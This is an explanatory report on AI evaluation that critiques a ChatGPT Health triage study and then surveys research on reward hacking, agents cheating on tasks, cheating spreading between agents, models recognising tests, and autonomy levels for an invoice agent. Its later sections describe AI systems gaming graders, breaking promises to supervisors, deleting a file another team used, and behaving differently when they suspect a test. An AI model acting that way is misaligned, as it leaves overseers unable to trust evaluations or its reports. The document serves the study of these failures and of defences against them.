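Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, ranging from a viral sore throat to diabetic ketoacidosis. Each had one version with only symptoms and medical history, and another that added objective data, such as laboratory results and vital signs. They then crossed four factors:

- The prompt described the patient as Black or did not mention race.
- The patient was a man or a woman.
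- A friend or relative had played down the symptoms, or the prompt included no such remark.
- The patient faced an obstacle to getting care, or the prompt mentioned none.

Sixty vignettes in 16 versions make 960 prompts. The team ran each one once, in a new conversation.

ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four urgency levels: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). Three physicians who co-wrote the study had independently assigned the correct levels using published guidelines, with very high agreement (kappa 0.90). Half the vignettes were clear cases with one correct level. The other half were edge cases, such as a suspected blood clot in the leg, for which the physicians accepted either of two adjacent levels.

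Every case came with the same instructions, which were to use only the information in the message, write an explanation of up to 150 words, choose one letter and state a confidence level. The tool had to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Its stated confidence proved a poor guide to accuracy.

### Accuracy at each level of urgency

In the clear cases, ChatGPT Health was most accurate in the middle of the scale:

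| Correct level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Correct with objective data | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | 65.6% | 4.7% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 86.2% | 67.5% |
| D: emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 43.8% | 53.1% |

The researchers suggest that extreme cases may be rare in the model's training data, but they did not test this.

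Most of the unnecessary caution occurred when the tool was given only symptoms. In those cases, it told 61 of 64 patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. Tangermann, in *ChatGPT Health Is Staggeringly Bad at Recognizing Life-Threatening Medical Emergencies*, mistakenly wrote that the tool sent 64 percent of people who did not need immediate care to the emergency room. It mostly told the patients counted in that figure to do things like book an appointment, as Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. The tool did send 35 of 160 patients to the emergency department when a doctor's visit within 48 hours would have been enough.

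About 96 percent of the edge-case answers were acceptable, and only 3 of 480 were less urgent than the physicians considered safe. But 24 of the 30 edge-case vignettes accepted either C or D, so a program that always answered C would have been right on all 24. Overall, it would have been right on 38 of the 60 vignettes while missing every clear emergency.

### Two scenarios behind the emergency figure

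Only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, had D as their single correct answer. A reviewer questioned the small sample, and the researchers agreed that it was small. They tested four textbook emergencies on 27 January, but OpenAI may have updated the model by then.

| Scenario | Understated with objective data | Understated without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
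| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 (15.6%) |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

The 51.6 percent is the average of 87.5 and 15.6 percent, so it describes neither scenario well. Adding the textbook emergencies lowers it to 33 of 192, or 17 percent. Neither figure estimates how often the tool misses emergencies in real use, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. The reviewer also pointed out that the answers changed little across the 16 versions of each case, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

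In all 33 errors, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with objective data, the patient's oxygen was slightly low and carbon dioxide slightly high. Raised carbon dioxide is a warning sign in an asthma attack because it can mean that the patient is tiring. In one explanation, the tool called it an early sign of poor ventilation but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In several explanations for the diabetic patient, it named ketoacidosis but treated normal potassium or the ability to sip water as reassuring. The researchers concluded that the tool recognised textbook emergencies but failed when the danger came from how the illness was likely to progress.

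Jones and others describe these failures as contradictions between the model's reasoning and its answer. However, the researchers saw only the short explanations that their prompt requested, not the model's hidden reasoning. In the published asthma examples, the explanation and the answer letter agree, since both treat the patient as ill but not in immediate danger. The phrase "Identified Respiratory Failure" in the title of Jones's episode therefore overstates what the tool wrote. The ketoacidosis examples fit the description of a contradiction better.

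### What a relative's remark changed

To measure the effect of a reassuring remark, the researchers counted how often a recommendation in the edge cases differed from the baseline answer for the same vignette. The baseline version described a man of unstated race, with no remark and no obstacle to care. Recommendations shifted in 32 of 240 answers with the remark (13.3 percent), four times as many as the 8 of 240 without it (3.3 percent).

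The study also reports an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. Tangermann's article and a Medical Brief report both restate this as the tool being nearly 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms. Alex's title describes it as a diagnosis that shifted "12x", although the study measured urgency, not diagnosis.

Confusing odds with risk explains only part of the mistake. The odds ratio from the pooled counts is (32/208)/(8/232), or about 4.5. The published figure is higher because it is *conditional*, meaning it compares the odds within the same vignette. Suppose all 40 shifts came from 6 of the 30 edge vignettes. Those six would have 48 answers with the remark, of which 32 shifted, and 48 without it, of which 8 shifted. The odds ratio within them would be (32/16)/(8/40), or 10, even though the remark still only quadrupled the number of shifts.

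Even the fourfold figure may be slightly too high, because the 240 answers without the remark include the 30 baseline answers, which cannot differ from themselves. Leaving them out gives 8 shifts in 210 answers, or 3.8 percent, and lowers the ratio to 3.5.

Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. These totals include the 8 shifts without the remark, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 shifts with the remark were towards less urgent care. At most 3 of the 21 shifts towards less urgent care led to advice below the level the physicians considered safe.

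In clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health understated the urgency in 15 of 112 answers with the reassuring remark and 20 of 112 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that such a remark can change a borderline recommendation, but no evidence that it made the tool miss more emergencies.

### Why the race and gender results do not show fairness

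In the same clear cases, the tool understated the urgency for 19 of 112 Black patients and 16 of 112 patients whose race the prompt did not mention. The odds ratio was 1.96, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds of an error. The tool also understated the urgency for 19 women and 16 men. A draft of the paper described the tool as resistant to such biases, but the researchers acknowledged in their reply to a reviewer that the result "does not exclude clinically meaningful under-triage of Black patients".

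More versions of the same cases would not have helped much, because 33 of the 35 errors in this comparison came from the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios. The tool was wrong on 28 of 32 asthma prompts, which left little room for race or gender to increase the error rate. The study also represented race with a single word, so it did not test names, dialects or other ethnic groups. Each of the eight planned tests covered only one factor, so they could not show whether, for example, a relative's remark had a larger effect when the patient was a Black woman.

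### The crisis banner

ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without objective data but in none of the 16 that included normal laboratory results. A reviewer thought this might be the most serious failure in the study and asked for more cases.

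The researchers then tested seven scenarios with and without objective data, using 14 vignettes and 224 prompts. The banner appeared in only 41 responses, all from 4 of the 14 vignettes. The new cases also showed that laboratory results don't always suppress the banner. For a patient whose antidepressants had failed, it appeared in responses to all 16 prompts with objective data but only 7 of the 16 without.

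The researchers call the pattern inverted because the banner appeared more reliably for this patient, who had not identified a method of self-harm, than for patients who had. The full counts give little support for this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 prompts (17 percent) in which the patient had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20 percent) in which the patient had not. The evidence that the banner was unreliable is much stronger, since ten vignettes, with 160 prompts in total, never triggered it.

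The banner is separate from the model's recommendation. In the study's clear psychiatric cases, the tool understated the urgency in only 1 of 64 answers. A company that tested only the recommendations could therefore miss a fault in the banner.

### Whether the prompts resembled real use

One reviewer objected that real users write long, disorganised messages and would probably call an ambulance in a true emergency. Another found the prompt unrealistic and suggested letting the tool answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the tool is available at all hours and does not refuse urgent questions, and that HealthBench, OpenAI's own health evaluation, covers emergency referrals. They said they had tested no other wording and listed the forced choice as a limitation. They also argued that their orderly prompts made the task easier, so real users would probably get no better results.

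A University of Oxford study gives that argument some support. According to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), the researchers gave people medical scenarios and asked them to consult a chatbot. Only 43 percent then chose the right next step. One participant described "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. Another described the same life-threatening condition less vividly, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home. OpenAI responded that the study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems.

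OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access at the time. The point about follow-up questions is a reasonable objection to treating 52 percent as a real-world error rate, but the reported statements included no new results on the study's cases.

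### A forced letter against free text

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the answer format directly. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they used the general models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their first study, they ran their own version of the asthma case 25 times requiring the models to choose a letter and 25 times letting them answer in their own words.

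| Model | Emergency care, forced letter | Emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models recommended emergency care every time in their own words but usually chose a less urgent option when they had to pick a lettered answer. Across 17 scenarios, accuracy was 70.1 percent when the models answered patient-style messages freely and 63.6 percent under the exam-like format. That comparison is harder to interpret because the patient-style messages also left out the general instructions included with the exam-like prompts. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the evaluation format, "not model capability", drives triage failure.

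The team also ran the original prompts for the two emergencies without objective data, in all 16 versions. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. For ketoacidosis, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in all 8 versions without the relative's remark but in only 1 of 8 with it. For asthma, it did so in 5 of 8 versions without the remark and 2 of 8 with it. The remark therefore affected Claude Opus 4.6 much more than it affected ChatGPT Health, and did so in clear emergencies. The test covered only two cases, with one run of each version, so it needs repeating.

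### The original cases in four formats

In their second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the baseline version of all 60 original vignettes. They varied the wording of the prompts and the form of the answers. One set of prompts kept the original wording, and the other used the same facts rewritten in a patient's voice. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency. Two LLM judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

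| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Urgency understated, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, accuracy on the patient-style messages was 5.7 points lower when the model answered in free text than when it had to choose a letter. With the original wording, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The team therefore dropped its earlier claim that natural conversation rescues performance and changed the paper's title.

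On the four emergency vignettes, the free-text answers to patient-style messages appear to reproduce the original 52 percent. But the judges gave a C to every answer they marked as too low, and many of these answers were more urgent than that letter suggests. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore such conditions, so they often chose C. When the same message required the models to answer with a letter, all 12 answers were D.

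Sixty percent of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on information the model did not have, and 37 percent asked the patient a question. A test that ends after one message treats these answers as final. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend conversations with scripted patient replies, so a model can ask its question before it is scored.

The correct answers are also open to dispute. The physician who reviewed 24 of the free-text answers, many chosen because they were hard to score, rated 20 of 23 as safe. The level the physician considered appropriate was within the original study's accepted range for only 6 of 15 contested answers. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. One physician's disagreement does not refute the three who agreed, but those three used the same guidelines, so their high agreement does not show that other doctors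 would set the same standard.

Because each format in the replication produced a new answer, the results cannot separate a change in the model's advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The six models also received only the baseline version of each case, on which ChatGPT Health had understated one of the four emergencies. The fair comparison for the 16.7 percent is therefore 1 in 4, not 52 percent.

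Even so, the replication makes one of the original failures look more serious. The six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs of the original prompt for the asthma case with objective data. ChatGPT Health chose it in only 3 of 16 versions of the case, and not in the baseline version that the six models received. Because the prompt was the same, its format cannot fully explain the failure. A likely reason is that ChatGPT Health ran on a weaker model, since the researchers' log lists GPT-5 mini. The asthma case without objective data is weaker evidence about ChatGPT Health, because the six models also rated it below an emergency in most runs of every format.

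### Where the format has its effect

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the format effect inside three small open models. They trained probes to tell from a model's internal activations whether a case was an emergency. While the models processed the patient's story, the probes separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. When the models chose a letter, the information about whether the case was an emergency was weaker, and most of the activity the researchers could trace related to the answer options.

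This suggests that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of a case into an answer. The direction of the effect varied even within one model family. Free text raised accuracy by 16.7 points in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but lowered it by 10 points in the 12-billion-parameter version. The measurements are correlations in models much smaller than commercial ones, so they do not prove the cause in ChatGPT Health.

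Other instructions given with a case can also change a model's score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a prompt that asked the models to reason like an experienced clinician and to distinguish how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention. On the patient-style messages, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0 percent with this prompt, compared with 74.2 percent in free text without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 80.8 to 66.7 percent. The team ran the new prompt only once per case, but differences this large suggest that a company should test its own system with the exact instructions it will use once deployed.

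### Later tests and newer models

A forced choice does not always produce a high rate of missed emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, also required one of four levels but found that the chatbots understated the urgency of 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5 percent. They overstated the urgency in 97 percent of all their errors. Accuracy was lowest, at 19.6 percent, for patients who needed an assessment within a week, whereas ChatGPT Health had done best at a similar level. The instructions told the chatbots that they were doing psychiatric triage and defined each level, which may have helped them recognise emergencies.

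In the 23 errors, as in the asthma failure, the chatbots often recognised that the patient had deteriorated severely but justified a less urgent level by noting that a classic danger sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. A company could write new test cases in which the usual sign is missing but the patient still needs emergency care.

Newer models also do better on breathing problems, though not perfectly. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, compared with 8 of 50 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 for Grok 4.1. The 95 percent confidence interval for ChatGPT-5.5's error rate is about 2 to 19 percent.

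OpenAI has since replaced the product that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. The replacement, Health in ChatGPT, is part of the main chat, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reported that, at the wider release, paying users received GPT-5.6 Sol and free users GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI says that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses to help improve its models, and that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks. An overall score cannot show whether the current product would send the asthma patient to hospital, but rerunning the original prompts would. Five people ran all 960 in three days, so a rerun need not take long.

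## Systems that satisfy the checks or recognise the test

If the current ChatGPT passed a rerun of the original 960 health prompts, the result could mislead in two ways. Training might have taught the model to write answers that graders accept without making its advice safer. The model might also recognise the published cases as a test and answer them more carefully than it answers patients. Both are only possibilities for those prompts, but researchers have measured both elsewhere.

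### Passing a check without doing the task

*Reward hacking* means earning a passing result by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. It differs from accidental judge bias, which can distort the grade of any output, because the system's behaviour has adapted to the flaw.

Suppose the invoice company adds a check that the agent searched past payments before drafting a new one. For invoice 20417-B, a search by supplier and amount finds the earlier payment for the same paper, but a search for the exact number "20417-B" finds nothing. Both searches pass the check, even though the second misses the duplicate payment.

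Training can teach the agent to prefer the narrow search. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a draft that passes every check and 0 for a case the agent escalates. On genuine invoices, the agent earns the point with either search. On an altered duplicate, it escalates after the broad search and earns 0 points, but pays after the narrow search and earns 1. If 5 percent of the training invoices are altered duplicates, the agent averages 0.95 points with the broad search and 1.00 with the narrow search.

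This can happen without the agent intending to deceive. The company could reverse the incentive by giving the point for escalating a duplicate and withholding it for paying one, but it would then need to know which training invoices are duplicates.

### Siding with the grader

An agent trained this way might learn only a bad search habit, or it might learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the general strategy *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

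The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although they needed it to finish. If R is the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, the measure is

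gap = R(grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty) − R(grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion)

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion and 24 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a late version, the rates were 87 and 9 percent, a gap of 78 points. The late version had already broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before it learned from any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion did not make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest, so good behaviour in a test could depend on what the model believes the test rewards.

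Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and leadership. Training a model to cheat on coding tests had a similar effect. In one comparison, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The evidence of a rise during ordinary training comes from a single run of an older model on mostly short programming tasks, so it does not show how strongly current products follow their graders.

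### How often agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

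The table combines rates from Gray Swan's site with others from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
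| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, so a model with a low score can still have a serious weakness in one kind of task. The results also depend on which scenarios are used. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie here, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes another benchmark on which Fable cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus in about 30 percent.

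Cheating can inflate a benchmark score considerably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1 percent. The strictest of three prompts, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still gained some passes by cheating under that prompt, and four models cheated more when given stronger instructions.

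These counts include only the cheating that was detected. The UK AI Security Institute has a language model read the full record of each run and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST has people confirm the cases its software finds, but also warns that it may miss others.

Evidence from everyday use is weaker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified user reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking. Nobody counted the runs that went well, so the reports cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

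### Cheating that spreads between agents

In some systems, agents can read one another's work and see whether it passed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when one of them cheats. The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor the program to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

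| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that cheats spread because acceptance acts as permission and because the record shows agents a method that works. Rejecting a cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

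Agents could also start cheating without seeing an example. One sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given that sentence. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. This difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

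In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12 percent after three rounds, instead of 30 percent. On a second problem, however, none of 3,055 agents in these networks cheated, so how much cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

Most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are therefore strong evidence that cheating can spread, but weak evidence of how often it spreads in business. If several invoice agents shared a record of earlier drafts, the company could remove the rejected ones, although Vaid has not tested whether that stops the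 copying.

### How researchers measure recognition of a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions, and asked up to five questions about which kind each record was. The models' AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each commercial family, the newest model did best.

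Some of the models' ability to recognise a test may come from irrelevant clues. In a separate experiment with real coding sessions, 11 percent of the variation in the models' ratings depended on which model had written the answers. A model that can recognise a test when asked may also never consider the question during ordinary work.

Researchers therefore also look in a model's reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one kind of safety test. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of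 American models within months. But the rate varies greatly between tests, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on the internal activations of six open models. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. On an honesty test, at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's scores barely predicted which answers contained one. The tests and conversations also differed in subject and style, so the probes may have partly detected those differences.

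### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual. To measure how this recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model identifies the situation as a test while keeping the task the same. Comparing an exam-like prompt with a natural one is not enough, because the answer format can change the result by itself.

Findings are mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering their internal signals of being tested, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found small effects at most.

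peralice added a line to a task with a tempting shortcut, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1, the previous version. This was a quick test in a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Models that recognise a test do not always do better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially, and giving it a false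 purpose made them substantially worse.

This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line mentioned both a benchmark and the behaviour it measured. It also fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes the grader rewards. A model's guess about what a test measures may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test.

Developers' reports do not always show how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools and a judge model to look for cases in which Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It reported such evidence in 43 percent of its behavioural audit records, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the report gives little information about whether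 those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

Models that recognise a test sometimes cheat on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers.

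### Tests built from real traffic

Building a test from real cases can make it harder to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed past conversations and had a new model write the next answer. The new model suspected a test about as often as models did in real use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between models, the paper reports that the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

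The method needs past traffic and a way to protect the privacy of the people in it. The invoice company would also have to recreate its payment records as they stood when each invoice arrived. A company with no traffic of its own could use public conversations, but OpenAI notes that chats people chose to share may be older and less sensitive than current use.

OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* acknowledges that purpose-built tests are better for rare but severe failures. If one payment in 10,000 goes to a fraudster, a replay of a whole day's payments would include only about one such case. Replays may also keep traces of the earlier model. When Li and colleagues had a new model rewrite up to the last nine messages of a conversation, the identity of the original model still explained 8 to 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed.

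### Hidden checks and planted shortcuts

An agent cannot easily tailor its work to a check it has never seen. Vaid recommends that a system mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Developers who use hidden tests have to write extra ones and replace any that leak. Hidden tests can also repeat the mistakes of visible ones. If the invoice company's hidden check also looked only for the presence of a search, the narrow search would still pass. An agent can also go looking for hidden tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research group METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find out about a hidden set of tests.

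Another approach is to plant shortcuts that software can detect when an agent takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) does this with coding tasks, so software can count the cheats without a human reader or an LLM judge. But the count covers only the planted shortcuts, and a model may learn to avoid shortcuts that look like bait. peralice found that Fable 5.2 rarely took planted shortcuts but seemed to exploit weak grading on an ordinary task about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

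### Checking outcomes instead of text

The invoice company could have ordinary code do the broad search instead of checking whether the agent searched. The agent could then no longer pass by searching for the wrong thing. State checks, such as the query to the bank after a payment, work the same way.

Such checks require access to the relevant records, and some outcomes, such as a duplicate that only an audit uncovers, become known too late. A check on the intended outcome can also miss damage elsewhere. The agent that deleted another team's file did free up storage, so a check of the available space would have passed. A better check would also confirm that files still in use were intact, but developers would have to anticipate what an agent might damage.

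### Comparing tests with production

A company can also measure the gap between test and production directly, as OpenAI has begun to do. Suppose the invoice agent approves 10 of 100 altered duplicates in a test, while an audit finds that it approved 25 of 100 in live traffic. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of about ±10. Finding 100 live duplicates takes a lot of staff time, and rarer failures may have too few cases to compare.

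The gap alone does not show that the agent recognised the test, because the live duplicates may have been harder. To find out, the company can replay them in the test environment. If the agent again approves about 25, the cases probably explain the gap. If it approves only about 10, something about the test environment changed its behaviour. The agent could have recognised the test, or it could have responded to a missing record or a different prompt, so the company would have to vary these one at a time. Even a gap of zero would not prove the agent safe, because it might make the same mistakes in both places.

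## Deciding how much a system may do without review

None of these tests can prove that the invoice agent is safe, so the company has to decide from incomplete evidence how much the agent may do without review. The company can grant this freedom in steps and require more evidence for each step.

### Four autonomy levels

| Autonomy level | What the agent does | When a person looks | Effect of a wrong draft |
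|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Drafts a payment that nobody uses | Afterwards, to compare it with a clerk's own decision | None |
| Approval before every action | Pays only after a clerk agrees | Before each payment | None, if the clerk notices |
| Review after every action | Pays at once | Soon after each payment | The company has to recover the money |
| Sampled review | Pays at once | After some payments | The company may never find out |

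Shadow mode gives the cleanest evidence, provided the clerk decides without seeing the agent's draft. If they agree, two separate readings of the invoice led to the same decision. Under approval, agreement means only that the clerk saw the draft and did not object. When the clerk and the agent differ in shadow mode, a third person has to check the records, because the clerk may be wrong. Shadow mode saves no labour, and it cannot show how suppliers would respond to the agent's actions.

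Reviewing every action afterwards takes as much labour as approving each one beforehand, but suppliers get their money sooner. It works well when the company can reverse a mistake, such as overpaying a regular supplier who will credit the difference. It is a poor choice for payments to a new bank account.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines five levels by the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the work, and a consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and acts. The last two roles are approver, which is closest to approval before every action, and observer, which is closest to both kinds of later review. The scale therefore distinguishes ways of working with an agent more finely than ways of checking it. It also defines the user as whoever makes the request. In a prescription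 service, the patient makes the request but a doctor does the checking, so the user's role does not show how much checking takes place.

Their main argument, which applies to either scale, is that autonomy is a design decision separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult someone before each action, or let a weaker one run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. They also distinguish autonomy from what an agent has the tools to do. The invoice company could therefore reduce risk without adding reviews, for instance by letting the agent pay only accounts already on file.

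### A separate level for each class of case

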